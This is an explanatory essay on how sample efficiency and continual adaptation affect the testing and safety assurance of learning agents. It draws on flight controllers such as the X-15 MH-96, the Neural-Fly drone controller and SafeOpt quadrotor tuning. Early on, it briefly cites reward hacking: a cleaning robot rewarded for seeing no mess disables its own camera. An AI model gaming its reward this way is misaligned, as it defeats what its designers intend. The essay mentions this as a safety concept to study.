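# How sample efficiency and adaptation affect the predictability and safety of learning agents

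## What sample efficiency, adaptation, predictability and verifiability mean

A learning agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and uses the results to change how it acts later. Examples include aircraft controllers that retune themselves in flight, robots that learn to grasp or walk by trial and error, and software assistants that adjust to the people who use them. Sample efficiency and adaptation make such agents useful. A sample-efficient agent needs few trials to become good at a task. An adaptive agent keeps changing its behaviour in response to new experience, often after release.

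Both properties matter for safety because engineers and regulators usually trust a machine based on its past behavior. They look at test records, proofs and hours of operation, which describe the machine as it was at the time. If the machine has learned something since, someone has to work out how much of the old evidence still applies. This is most urgent when the agent moves a physical body that can hit people or break things.

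### The agent, its policy and its learning rule

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the example of a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. At each step, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image of a spill, and chooses an action, such as mopping. It then receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Everything outside the robot, including the staff, is its environment. The reward only stands in for what the designers want, so a robot can score well without doing what they intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and an example is a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its own camera.

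The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose weights are the numbers that training sets. A learning rule is the procedure that changes the policy in response to experience. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on agents that go on learning in use, defines the two as separate functions. The policy takes the agent's summary of its history and returns a probability for each action. The learning rule takes the history and returns a probability for each policy the agent could adopt. Two robots with identical policies on Monday can therefore behave differently on Friday if only one robot's learning rule was still running.

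Behdin and colleagues use a small network as an example. Its learning rule changes each weight in the direction that reduces error, and the step size sets how large each change is. If the designer lets the step size shrink to zero, the weights stop changing and the network keeps one policy, but if the step size never reaches zero, the weights keep changing. A frozen policy is one whose weights no longer change after release. Continual learning is learning that goes on after release and carries over from one use to the next.

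### Counting samples, computing and time

Sample efficiency describes how few samples an agent needs to reach a specified level of performance. A sample may be one interaction with the environment or one training example, so a sample count is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one sample. For a cleaning robot, 200 samples could mean 200 strokes of a mop or 200 afternoons of cleaning.

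Sample efficiency is also separate from computational efficiency and speed. A simulator can run a thousand copies of the robot at once and collect a million mop strokes in a morning, which is fast but uses a lot of computing and many samples. A physical robot that stops after every stroke to recalculate its whole policy is slower but uses less computing and fewer samples. Behdin and colleagues cite research on moving policies from simulators to real robots that cut the real-world samples needed for a grasping task from 580,000 to 5,000. The reduction doesn't account for the computing used to replace those real grasps.

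Samples are scarce when a task cannot be repeated. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay about language models, contrasts programming with real-world work. A laboratory can set a thousand agents to work on copies of the same software project, but it cannot rerun a court case or an election a thousand times. The essay is an opinion piece with no measurements, though its point about repetition plainly holds for machines that wear out or fall over. It also distinguishes sample efficiency in training from sample efficiency within a session. A model may need vast amounts of data in training and then learn a new task from a handful of examples. Within-session efficiency matters more for predicting behaviour in use, because it determines how little new experience can change what the agent does.

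Sample efficiency comes mostly from information that the agent gets from sources other than new samples. One source is the prior, which is what a learner assumes or already knows before the new samples arrive, including what it learned in pretraining. A cleaning robot that has practised on many simulated floors only has to find out which of them it is on. The robot can also store old interactions and train on them repeatedly. This has limits because the data came from earlier policies. Behdin and colleagues point out that policy-gradient methods, a common family of learning rules, need fresh samples from the current policy, so each update makes the previous data stale. A third option is to learn a model of the environment, which predicts what will follow an action, and practise against the predictions, but errors in the model then become errors in the policy. Finally, a person can demonstrate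 the task. The robot then skips the clumsy early phase but learns little about recovering from mistakes the demonstrator never made.

All four routes to sample efficiency change what an assessor has to check, because a behaviour learned from fewer new samples depends more on the prior, the stored data, the model or the demonstrator.

### Three kinds of adaptation

Adaptation is a change in behaviour in response to new experience, whether or not the weights change. It takes at least three forms, some much harder to test than others.

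An agent can estimate a hidden condition while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the robot's designers trained its network on floors across the full range of slipperiness. In use, the network infers from the last second of wheel motion that the floor is wet, and the robot slows down. An observer sees the robot adapt, but training had already fixed its response to each pattern of wheel motion. Testers can run the finished network on different floors and record how the robot behaves.

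An agent can also store memories. The robot might record that coffee spills appear by the lifts on Monday mornings, and go there first. Its weights are again unchanged, but its behaviour now depends on memories it adds as it works, so two robots with the same network can act quite differently if their memories differ. Language agents, which are language models with tools and often stored notes like these, can keep what they learn at several such levels.

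Alternatively, the learning rule can keep changing the weights themselves. This allows the widest range of new behaviour, including behaviour that no tester has seen, because in principle the policy can become anything the network can represent.

These distinctions are not sharp. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning from context, where a language model picks up a task from the text in front of it, can in principle count as continual learning if the text is treated as part of the agent's changing internal state. They leave open whether a limited amount of text is enough for continual learning. The choice of description hardly matters for testing. A frozen network with a long memory is a fixed function of a very long input, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so knowing that the weights are frozen tells them less about how the network will behave than it might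 seem.

### Promises about a policy and promises about a learning rule

Predictability is how well anyone can forecast an agent's behaviour in a future situation from what they know now. Verifiability is how far someone can prove a stated property of the behaviour, or support it with tests that have a known error rate. Either can be high when the other is low. A caretaker who has watched the robot for a year may guess its route correctly every evening without being able to prove anything about it, while an engineer may prove that the robot never exceeds walking pace without knowing where it will go next.

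A guarantee can apply to one policy, for example that a network with its current weights keeps a robot below one metre per second. This guarantee lapses when the weights change. A guarantee can also apply to the learning rule, so that every policy the rule can reach stays below that speed. This kind survives updates but is harder to obtain, because it has to hold for every sequence of experiences the robot might have, and proving it usually requires assumptions about the environment. Engineers often take the easier route of adding a runtime guard, a separate component that checks or overrides the agent's actions while it operates. A limiter on the motor, for instance, enforces the speed limit whatever the policy does. The proof then covers only the limiter, so it gives no assurance about other behaviour, such as what the robot sprays on the carpet.

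A safety constraint is a limit on states or actions that the agent must respect. Whether it applies during learning or only afterward matters, because a robot can break several limits while learning a policy that respects them all. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Avoiding such harm during learning is the problem of safe exploration. A robot that did no damage while learning in an office may still be dangerous on a factory floor, because the inputs there are unlike those it learned from. Researchers call this change in inputs distributional shift.

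Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that freezing the policy at release would be safer, because testers can examine a fixed policy exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish its limits beforehand. They answer that the world changes anyway. Parts wear and users change their habits, so a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to retrain it, which carries its own risks. They limit their argument to agents that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after release and cannot reach the best possible policy. The second condition excludes a checkers program that plays perfectly, for example, because it has nothing left to learn.

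Evidence about a frozen policy also goes out of date, but that does not make a continual learner easier to verify. An assessor has to track changes in the world in both cases, and with a continual learner also has to track changes in the agent. These changes interact, because the agent's actions partly determine what it experiences next.

### Speed against steadiness

A small calculation shows why fast adaptation has a price. Let the cleaning robot keep an estimate x of how much grip the floor offers. Each step brings a noisy measurement y, and the robot updates its estimate by

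x ← (1 − α)x + αy

where α, between 0 and 1, is the step size. The new estimate is a blend of the old one and the latest measurement.

Suppose the robot now rolls from a dry floor onto a wet one. On average, each update shrinks the gap between the estimate and the truth to 1 − α times its previous size. After n samples, the gap is on average (1 − α)ⁿ times its original size, so the robot has closed a fraction 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of it.

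Noise, however, is a reason to choose a smaller α. If the measurement errors are independent with variance σ² and the floor doesn't change, the variance V of the estimate settles at the value that another update would leave unchanged, so V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ². Solving for V gives ασ²/(2 − α).

| Step size α | Share of a sudden change closed after four samples | Steady-state variance | Typical wobble (standard deviation) |
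|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.33σ² | 0.58σ |
| 0.05 | 19% | 0.026σ² | 0.16σ |

With the small step, the robot needs about 54 samples to close the same 94% of the gap. At ten measurements a second, it spends more than five seconds on a wet floor with a badly wrong estimate, compared with less than half a second with the large step. However, the large step makes the variance of the estimate 13 times as high, so the robot's speed keeps wavering even when the floor has not changed. An observer would find it hard to tell adaptation from noise.

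A larger step α makes the robot adapt faster, but it also makes the robot's estimate more sensitive to noise. At α = 1, the estimate is just the last measurement, so the robot closes the whole gap in one sample but has no protection from noise. A designer can make the step large just after a change and small otherwise, but the robot then needs some way to tell a change from a run of bad measurements. To provide one, the designer has to build in an assumption about what changes look like.

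Such an assumption is a prior, and a good prior eases the trade-off. Suppose that offices have only two floor conditions, dry and wet, that their grip differs by 4σ, and that the robot has learned both values in training. After the floor changes, the robot averages four measurements and picks the nearer value. The average has a standard deviation of σ/2, and the halfway mark is 2σ from either value. If the errors follow the normal curve, the robot chooses wrongly about three times in 100,000. When it chooses correctly, its estimate equals the true value and no longer fluctuates with measurement noise, so it gains both speed and steadiness from the same four measurements.

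The gain lasts only while the prior is true. If somebody spills oil, the robot will settle on whichever of its two known values is nearer, and further measurements will never correct it. The plain averaging rule may be slow or jittery, but it would eventually reach the correct value. An assessor who wants to rely on the fast robot therefore needs to know which floors its training covered.

### What test evidence is worth after a change

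Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of trials. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p for small p. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

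Drug safety specialists use the same rule. If none of n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, they set the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk at 3/n, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

The best-known application to machines is the RAND Corporation's 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would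 need 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, and the fleet could cover them in two months. Testing alone can therefore settle claims about common failures, but it is nearly hopeless for rare ones.

The figure of 275 million miles depends on the assumption that every mile carries the same chance of failure, regardless of what happened on earlier miles. This assumption fits learning agents poorly. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that it requires a finished vehicle and unchanging conditions. They also observe that developers typically update their vehicles during road testing.

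Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the conditions for software in general. Testers must draw the trials independently from the mix of situations that occurs in actual use, keep the configuration fixed, reset the system between trials and judge failures accurately. If trials depend on one another, 2,000 of them can provide far less information than 2,000 independent ones. A tester who makes a hundred passes along one corridor on one morning learns little about other corridors. Real systems meet these conditions only loosely, even when they don't learn. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied the software monitors that decide whether a self-driving car should intervene. Because successive decisions may be linked, they call the assumption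 of independent, identical trials "only approximate, at best".

Test results support weaker claims about an agent that keeps learning. Suppose a cleaning robot updates its policy after every 100 trials and passes all 3,000 trials. The record then covers 30 policies with 100 trials each. For the latest policy, 100 passes support only the claim that it fails less than about 3% of the time, which is 30 times weaker than the 0.1% bound that 3,000 passes would support for a fixed policy. The full record does support the claim that the 30 policies' average failure rate was below 0.1%, but the average would be the same if one policy failed 3% of the time and the other 29 never failed. After the next update, the robot will work in the office with a 31st policy that has not been tested.

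To carry the old evidence forward, an assessor needs a reason to think that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues worked out what such a reason is worth. Their method asks the assessor for a few beliefs that he can justify, and then calculates with the least favourable probability distribution that fits them. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, in place of RAND's 275 million, to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. (Confidence here means a degree of belief, which differs from the sense in RAND's calculation, as Zhao and colleagues stress.)

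Suppose version A completes its 69 million miles and the maker replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no new miles. If he is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million. If he is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than A did. Zhao and colleagues explain that B can need more miles than A, even though there is now more evidence, because the assessor had strong grounds for trusting A's design but trusts B only because of his weaker belief that it is at least as good as A.

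These figures are illustrations based on assumed beliefs, and the least favourable distribution makes them pessimistic. Still, they show how much a little doubt about an update weakens the evidence from a long test record. An agent that updates itself every day would need a new argument of this kind every day, and a sound one would have to be based on knowledge of the learning rule.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple runtime safety subsystem that does not learn might keep the whole vehicle's failure rate roughly constant while the learning parts change, so that miles driven before an update would still count as evidence of safety. They call this a first approximation, because each update also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

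The tester can also test the learning rule. Each trial is then a complete run of learning from a fresh start, under conditions drawn from the same distribution as in use. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a thousand contains a failure. Updates within a run do not invalidate this claim, because each trial includes them. If each run takes 100 interactions, the test takes 300,000. A more sample-efficient rule that finishes learning in ten interactions would need only 30,000. In either case, the claim does not cover an agent that keeps learning beyond the length of the tested runs.

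## Flight controllers that retune themselves in the air

The tail surfaces that steer an aircraft have a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the edge of space. The designer of a conventional autopilot works out beforehand how strongly the surfaces should respond in each condition and stores the settings in a table. An adaptive controller instead adjusts its own settings in flight, using measurements of how the aircraft responds. Adaptive controllers have flown since the late 1950s, so there is a long record of what engineers can and cannot prove about a machine that changes while it operates. In this section, a sample is one set of sensor readings.

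### How the X-15 set its own gains

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 dropped it at 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet and exceed six times the speed of sound before gliding back to land. Two of the three aircraft had conventional controllers, while the third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller built by Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked.

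The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation. The MH-96 compared this with the rate measured by gyroscopes, multiplied the difference by a number called the gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the stick closely, but if the gain is too high, each correction comes late and overshoots, and the aircraft oscillates. The critical gain is the value at which oscillation begins.

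The MH-96 found the critical gain by approaching it. It raised the gain until the surfaces began to quiver in a limit cycle, which is a self-sustaining oscillation of steady size, and then adjusted the gain to keep the quiver below a preset level. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 reanalysis, reconstruct the signal behind these adjustments as

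y = |filtered control signal| − k

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability was likely, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when y was negative.

This method did not require accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In NASA's simulator, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling even when engineers altered the aircraft so much that a pilot could not fly it unaided. Pilots also preferred the MH-96 during reentry, when conditions changed fastest.

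However, the quiver was only an indirect sign of how close the gain was to its critical value. Electrical noise, turbulence and sharp stick movements could add to the signal, so the gain fell when it should have stayed high. Slack in the mechanical linkages hid the quiver. In thin air, the control surfaces had so little effect that the gain climbed to its maximum. During descent, the surfaces became effective again, but the slack delayed the drop in gain.

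The most dangerous distortion came from saturation, which occurs when a component reaches its limit and cannot respond to further demands. NASA found that large commands could saturate the electronics and mask the quiver. The gain then rose past its critical value when it should have fallen.

The controller could move the X-15's two tail surfaces only 15 degrees either side of a central position, at no more than about 26 degrees per second, so a full swing took over a second. When the controller commanded faster movement, the surfaces lagged behind, and the lag contributed to the oscillation. The same two surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no movement available for roll. NASA recorded two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

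### The loss of the third X-15

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and the instruments, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, which suppress oscillation. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the nose began to drift to the right. Ground controllers kept telling him his heading was good.

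Adams then switched to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, but he left the MH-96 engaged. Nearly four minutes after launch, he radioed that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of it about half a minute later, upside down in a 45-degree dive. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* credits the recovery to his technique and the aircraft's natural stability. Seven seconds after the recovery, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

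The accounts agree that the controller failed during the dive but differ on how it contributed to the breakup. In NASA's 1971 version, saturation removed damping and effective control, so the violent motions left over from the spin continued until they broke the airframe. Barshi and colleagues instead attribute the destructive loads to the controller's own oscillation of the control surfaces.

They nevertheless place the MH-96 last in a longer chain of causes. The chain began with the electrical fault, which they trace to managers who had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment. Ground control did not abort the flight despite clear signs of malfunction, and they think aborting would very likely have saved the aircraft. Adams seems to have mistaken one display mode of the main attitude instrument for the other. He also failed to correct the drift, and forgot to disengage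 the MH-96 when he took direct control, which would probably have prevented the final oscillation. They still fault the controller's design, because it was known to oscillate near maximum gain and because a failure inside it could interfere with the pilot's own control.

The original accident board put more weight on the pilot's condition. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it recommended screening future X-15 pilots for susceptibility to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise argue that failures of power, control and instruments shaped his decisions. None of these accounts supports a simple verdict of pilot error or controller error.

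Before the accident, the MH-96 had made 64 flights without losing an aircraft. By the rule in the previous section, 64 independent successes support only the claim that fewer than about 5% of flights end in a loss. NASA's reliability model predicted 200 hours between failures, twice the figure for the conventional controller. But such models cover only part failures, and a limit cycle can destroy an aircraft even when every part of the controller works as built.

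### A proof of stability and its conditions

No one had proved mathematically that the MH-96 would remain stable. For modern adaptive controllers, engineers usually prove stability with a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in the 1890s. They define a quantity that measures the total error and is zero only when there is no error, then show that it must keep falling. Similarly, a marble in a bowl loses energy to friction, so we know it will settle at the bottom without calculating its path. For an adaptive controller, the quantity has to include errors in both the settings and the flight path, because each can make the other worse.

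Dydek and colleagues used this approach to redesign the X-15's controller and compared the result with the MH-96 in simulation. They assumed the electrical fault had removed 80% of the effect of the right-hand tail surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, while the controller's gains entered a limit cycle. The aircraft completed the flight with the new controller. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have returned safely with a modern controller.

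The simulation does not support such a broad claim. Dydek and colleagues assumed a lasting loss of one control surface's effect, but the real electrical disturbance ended several seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, although the real one did. The researchers suggest this is because Adams used recovery techniques that their pilot model lacks.

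The redesigned controller directly addresses one kind of saturation, in which a control surface has reached the end of its travel but the aircraft is still off course. A simple adaptive rule would respond to the remaining error by commanding more movement, which the surface could not deliver. The redesigned controller calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest. It also caps the size of its adaptive settings.

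To do this, the controller must be given the limit in advance, along with the direction in which each surface acts. If a fault reversed a surface's effect, the proof would no longer apply. The engineers designed the controller around ten flight conditions along the planned path, and an aircraft spinning at five times the speed of sound is far from all of them. The supporting proof, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, guarantees bounded errors only when commands change "sufficiently slowly".

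The simulation also differs from the accident in how fast the control surfaces can move. Dydek and colleagues limit the simulated surfaces' travel to 30 degrees but specify no limit on their speed, whereas the MH-96 drove the real surfaces to their maximum speed. A proof that covers the limit on travel does not necessarily cover a limit on speed, because a surface well inside its range can still reach its commanded position too late. In 2008 they called their design "provably correct". In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they gave it a name that refers to the saturation it accommodates, which is in magnitude.

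### Neural networks that adapt in flight

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in the adaptive part of its controller. The network adjusted itself in flight to compensate for damage. In one series of tests, engineers simulated a jammed horizontal tail surface, and pilots tried to hold formation with the adaptation on and with it off. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch but also made the aircraft prone to roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other.

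In 2008, Stephen Jacklin, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, listed the obstacles to approving such controllers for ordinary airspace. There was no agreed certification process. Engineers lacked adequate tools for checking whether a learning algorithm would remain stable and how quickly it would converge. They also lacked measures of acceptable performance in abnormal flight.

The drone controller Neural-Fly makes stability easier to check by restricting what can change during flight. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network before flight and froze its weights, so the controller updates only a small set of coefficients in the air. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, they argue that retraining a whole network on board would be too slow for a controller that must react many times a second, and could produce unpredictable outputs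 that destabilise the drone.

The split depends on an assumption about wind. The force on a drone varies with its speed, tilt and motor commands in a complicated way, but O'Connell and colleagues suppose that the same basic patterns recur in every wind, in different proportions. The network computes the patterns, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, from the drone's motion. The coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on give the proportions. The estimated wind force is then

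f = φ₁a₁ + φ₂a₂ + …

To find the patterns, the researchers flew a 2.6 kg drone on random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 metres per second. These 12 minutes of flight gave 36,000 samples, and training took another five minutes on a desktop computer. During training, a second network learned to predict the wind from the first network's outputs, and the first network was penalised when those predictions were correct. This pushed information about the particular wind out of the patterns and into the coefficients. The training procedure also limited how sharply the first network's output could change with its input.

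### The update law and its error bound

In flight, the controller corrects its coefficients using two kinds of error. With one coefficient, one direction of motion and constant tuning, the law takes the form

da/dt = Pφ(e/R + s) − λa

Here e is the measured wind force minus the estimate, and s combines the drone's position and velocity errors. P sets the speed of adaptation, and R is larger when the force measurements are noisier. If the wind strengthens and pushes the drone ahead of its intended path, the measured force exceeds the estimate. The force and tracking errors both raise the coefficient, so the controller pushes back harder. The last term slowly pulls the coefficient towards zero, which stops it from drifting when the flight provides little information about it.

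A short calculation shows why this rule keeps errors bounded. Let a* be the correct coefficient, let ã = a − a* be the error in the estimate, and let d be the part of the wind force that the learned patterns cannot express. The drone has mass m, and the controller adds a correcting force −Ks. With noise-free measurements, the drone then obeys

m ds/dt = −Ks − φã + d

Now define a Lyapunov quantity, V = ½ms² + ½ã²/P, which adds the flight error to the coefficient error. Differentiating it and substituting the two laws gives

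dV/dt = −Ks² − (φ²/R + λ/P)ã² + sd + ã[φd/R − (λa* + da*/dt)/P]

The product φsã appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. The update law contains s to produce this cancellation, without which coefficient errors and flight errors could amplify each other. The first two terms on the right always reduce V, and they grow with the square of the errors. The other terms can increase V, but they grow only in proportion to the errors. Large errors therefore shrink until they reach a band around zero.

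The width of the band depends on the force d that the patterns miss, the pull λa* towards zero, and the speed da*/dt at which the wind changes. Measurement noise would also widen it. The proof therefore guarantees a bounded error, which is useful only if the bound is smaller than the space available. In one demonstration, the drone flew through a gate in a wind of 3.1 metres per second with about 10 centimetres to spare.

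O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone in a wind tunnel for six laps of a figure-of-eight in each wind condition. The table gives mean position errors in centimetres. The conventional controller corrects for wind by slowly accumulating past errors. INDI and L1 are established adaptive methods that estimate the wind force without a learned model.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
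|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly without learned patterns | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Averaged over the five conditions, Neural-Fly's error was 66% lower than the conventional controller's, 42% lower than L1's and 35% lower than INDI's. Training the network on a different drone, about half as heavy, added less than 1.5 centimetres to the error in any condition. This is good evidence that the network had learned something general about how air acts on drones.

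The averages don't show that Neural-Fly's advantage over INDI fell from 54% in still air to 14% in the strongest steady wind, which was about twice as fast as any in the training data. Each controller also flew only six laps in each of five conditions, just over three minutes in total. That is enough to compare average accuracy but too little to learn much about rare failures.

### Beyond the motors' limits and the training data

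The proof for Neural-Fly assumes that the motors deliver the force that the controller commands. The test drone's motors can produce a thrust of 2.2 times its weight, so while holding its height it can push sideways with at most √(2.2² − 1), or about 1.96, times its weight. A stronger wind force would carry it away whatever coefficients the controller used.

Saturation also disrupts the learning. The equation for ds/dt gains an extra term for the missing force, so the bound no longer follows. As the drone falls further behind its path, s keeps raising the coefficient, although a higher coefficient cannot produce more thrust. The other two terms in the update law restrain the rise, but the coefficient can still end up too high. If it does, the controller will push too hard when the wind drops, until the coefficient comes back down. The X-15 redesign avoids this by removing the effect of the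 limit from the error before adapting. A drone controller could do the same if it had accurate values for its motors' limits, but an ageing battery lowers those limits during the flight.

When a disturbance is unlike the training data, the proof still holds, but d is larger, so the guaranteed band is wider. The drone stayed on course in the strongest wind, but its mean error tripled, from 2.9 centimetres in still air to 8.7. The proof doesn't give the size of d in a wind nobody has tested, or after a propeller chips, so the designers have to measure it or assume a limit.

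Restricting adaptation still makes an assessor's job much easier. The network is fixed, so engineers can set the coefficients to chosen values, including bad ones, and test how the drone flies with each. If the controller also kept every coefficient within fixed limits, as the X-15 redesign does, these tests could cover the range of policies it might reach in use. A separate runtime guard could enforce the limits. But the limits would also restrict how much the controller could correct, so if a fault needed a coefficient outside them, the drone would stay off course however long it kept learning.

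## A quadrotor that tunes itself within a safety limit

A drone can also learn between flights. It flies with one set of controller settings, records a score, and uses all the scores so far to choose the next settings. Each flight takes time and wears the machine, and a bad choice can crash it, so the learner has to be sample-efficient and safe. One family of methods uses a single statistical tool, the Gaussian process, to try to achieve both. In this section, a sample is one trial of a controller unless stated otherwise.

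### Balancing a pole after seconds of practice

In 2011, Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen showed that such a model can need very little experience. Their program, PILCO, had to push a motorised cart back and forth until a pole hanging from it swung upright, then keep the pole balanced. PILCO started without a physical model of the cart and learned the task from 17.5 seconds of experience on the real machine.

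After each trial, PILCO fitted a Gaussian process to the recorded motion. This model predicted how the cart and pole would respond to any push, with error bars that were narrow near recorded motion and wide elsewhere. PILCO then simulated whole trials inside the model, carrying the error bars forward at each step, and adjusted its policy to lower the expected loss. It ran the new policy on the real cart, added the data and repeated the cycle.

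PILCO averaged over the outcomes that were plausible under its model, so a policy that worked only if one uncertain prediction was right scored poorly. A policy tuned only to the model's most likely prediction would exploit the model's errors.

However, PILCO used its error bars only to learn faster. It had no rule against trying a policy that might do damage. Such a rule was hardly necessary for a pole, which hurts nobody when it falls, but a drone needs one from its first flight.

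### How SafeOpt chooses a flight

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses the error bars to decide which trials to allow. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied it for the first time to a real robot, a small commercial quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways, and a camera system tracked it for five seconds. The program could change two gains, one that set how hard the drone tilted in response to a position error and one that damped its speed.

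The researchers modelled the score as an unknown function of the two gains, rather than modelling the drone's physics. For every pair of gains, the Gaussian process predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which give a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ. A larger β makes the bounds wider and more cautious, and the researchers used β = 2.

The search starts from a pair of gains that the engineers already know to be safe, even if it flies badly. Before each flight, SafeOpt collects every pair whose lower bound clears the safety limit. It will only fly pairs from this safe set. Within the set, it looks for two kinds of candidate:

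- Possible winners have an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, so they might turn out to be the best settings.
- Possible expanders lie where a very good result would bring new settings into the safe set.

SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds. Suppose one pair in the middle of the set might be the best and has bounds four points apart, while a mediocre pair at the edge could expand the set and has bounds ten points apart. SafeOpt tries the edge pair first, then returns to the middle once the gap at the edge has shrunk below four points.

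The quadrotor's program could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone. Over 30 flights, it first tested pairs close to the starting point, then tried a wider range, and finally concentrated on the best region. The drone's response became fast and smooth, and none of the flights fell below the limit. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same model without the safety rule, would have started with the pair with the most uncertain prediction, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

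In this experiment, the safety limit was a minimum score, set so that the drone would not fly much worse than it did with its starting gains. An unstable drone usually scores badly, but a high score doesn't rule out every danger. A controller with high gains can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) therefore gave each safety constraint its own model. One constraint could limit how close the drone gets to an obstacle during the flight. When they left the safety constraints out of one of their quadrotor problems, the search eventually tried unsafe settings.

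In another version, the drone uses what it learned at one flying speed to tune itself for another. The safety proof for this version requires at least one setting already known to be safe at each new speed. Without one, the program has to stop and get input from an expert.

### One round with a single gain

The following numbers are invented. Let a drone have one gain, which can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a score whose safety limit is zero. Before any flight, the designer expects scores near zero with a standard deviation of 10. The designer also has to say how similar the scores of neighbouring gains are likely to be. In a Gaussian process, a formula called the kernel does this. A common choice makes the correlation between two gains a distance d apart

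r = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ says how far a result carries. Here ℓ = 2.

The engineers know that gain 1 is safe. The drone flies with it and scores 12, with a measurement noise of standard deviation 1. The model's predictions for the other gains are then

μ = (100/101) × 12r and σ² = 100 × (1 − (100/101)r²)

With β = 2, this gives the following bounds.

| Gain | Correlation with gain 1 | μ | σ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Allowed? |
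|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 13.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.88 | 10.5 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 20.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.61 | 7.2 | 8.0 | −8.7 | 23.2 | No |
| 4 | 0.32 | 3.9 | 9.5 | −15.1 | 22.8 | No |

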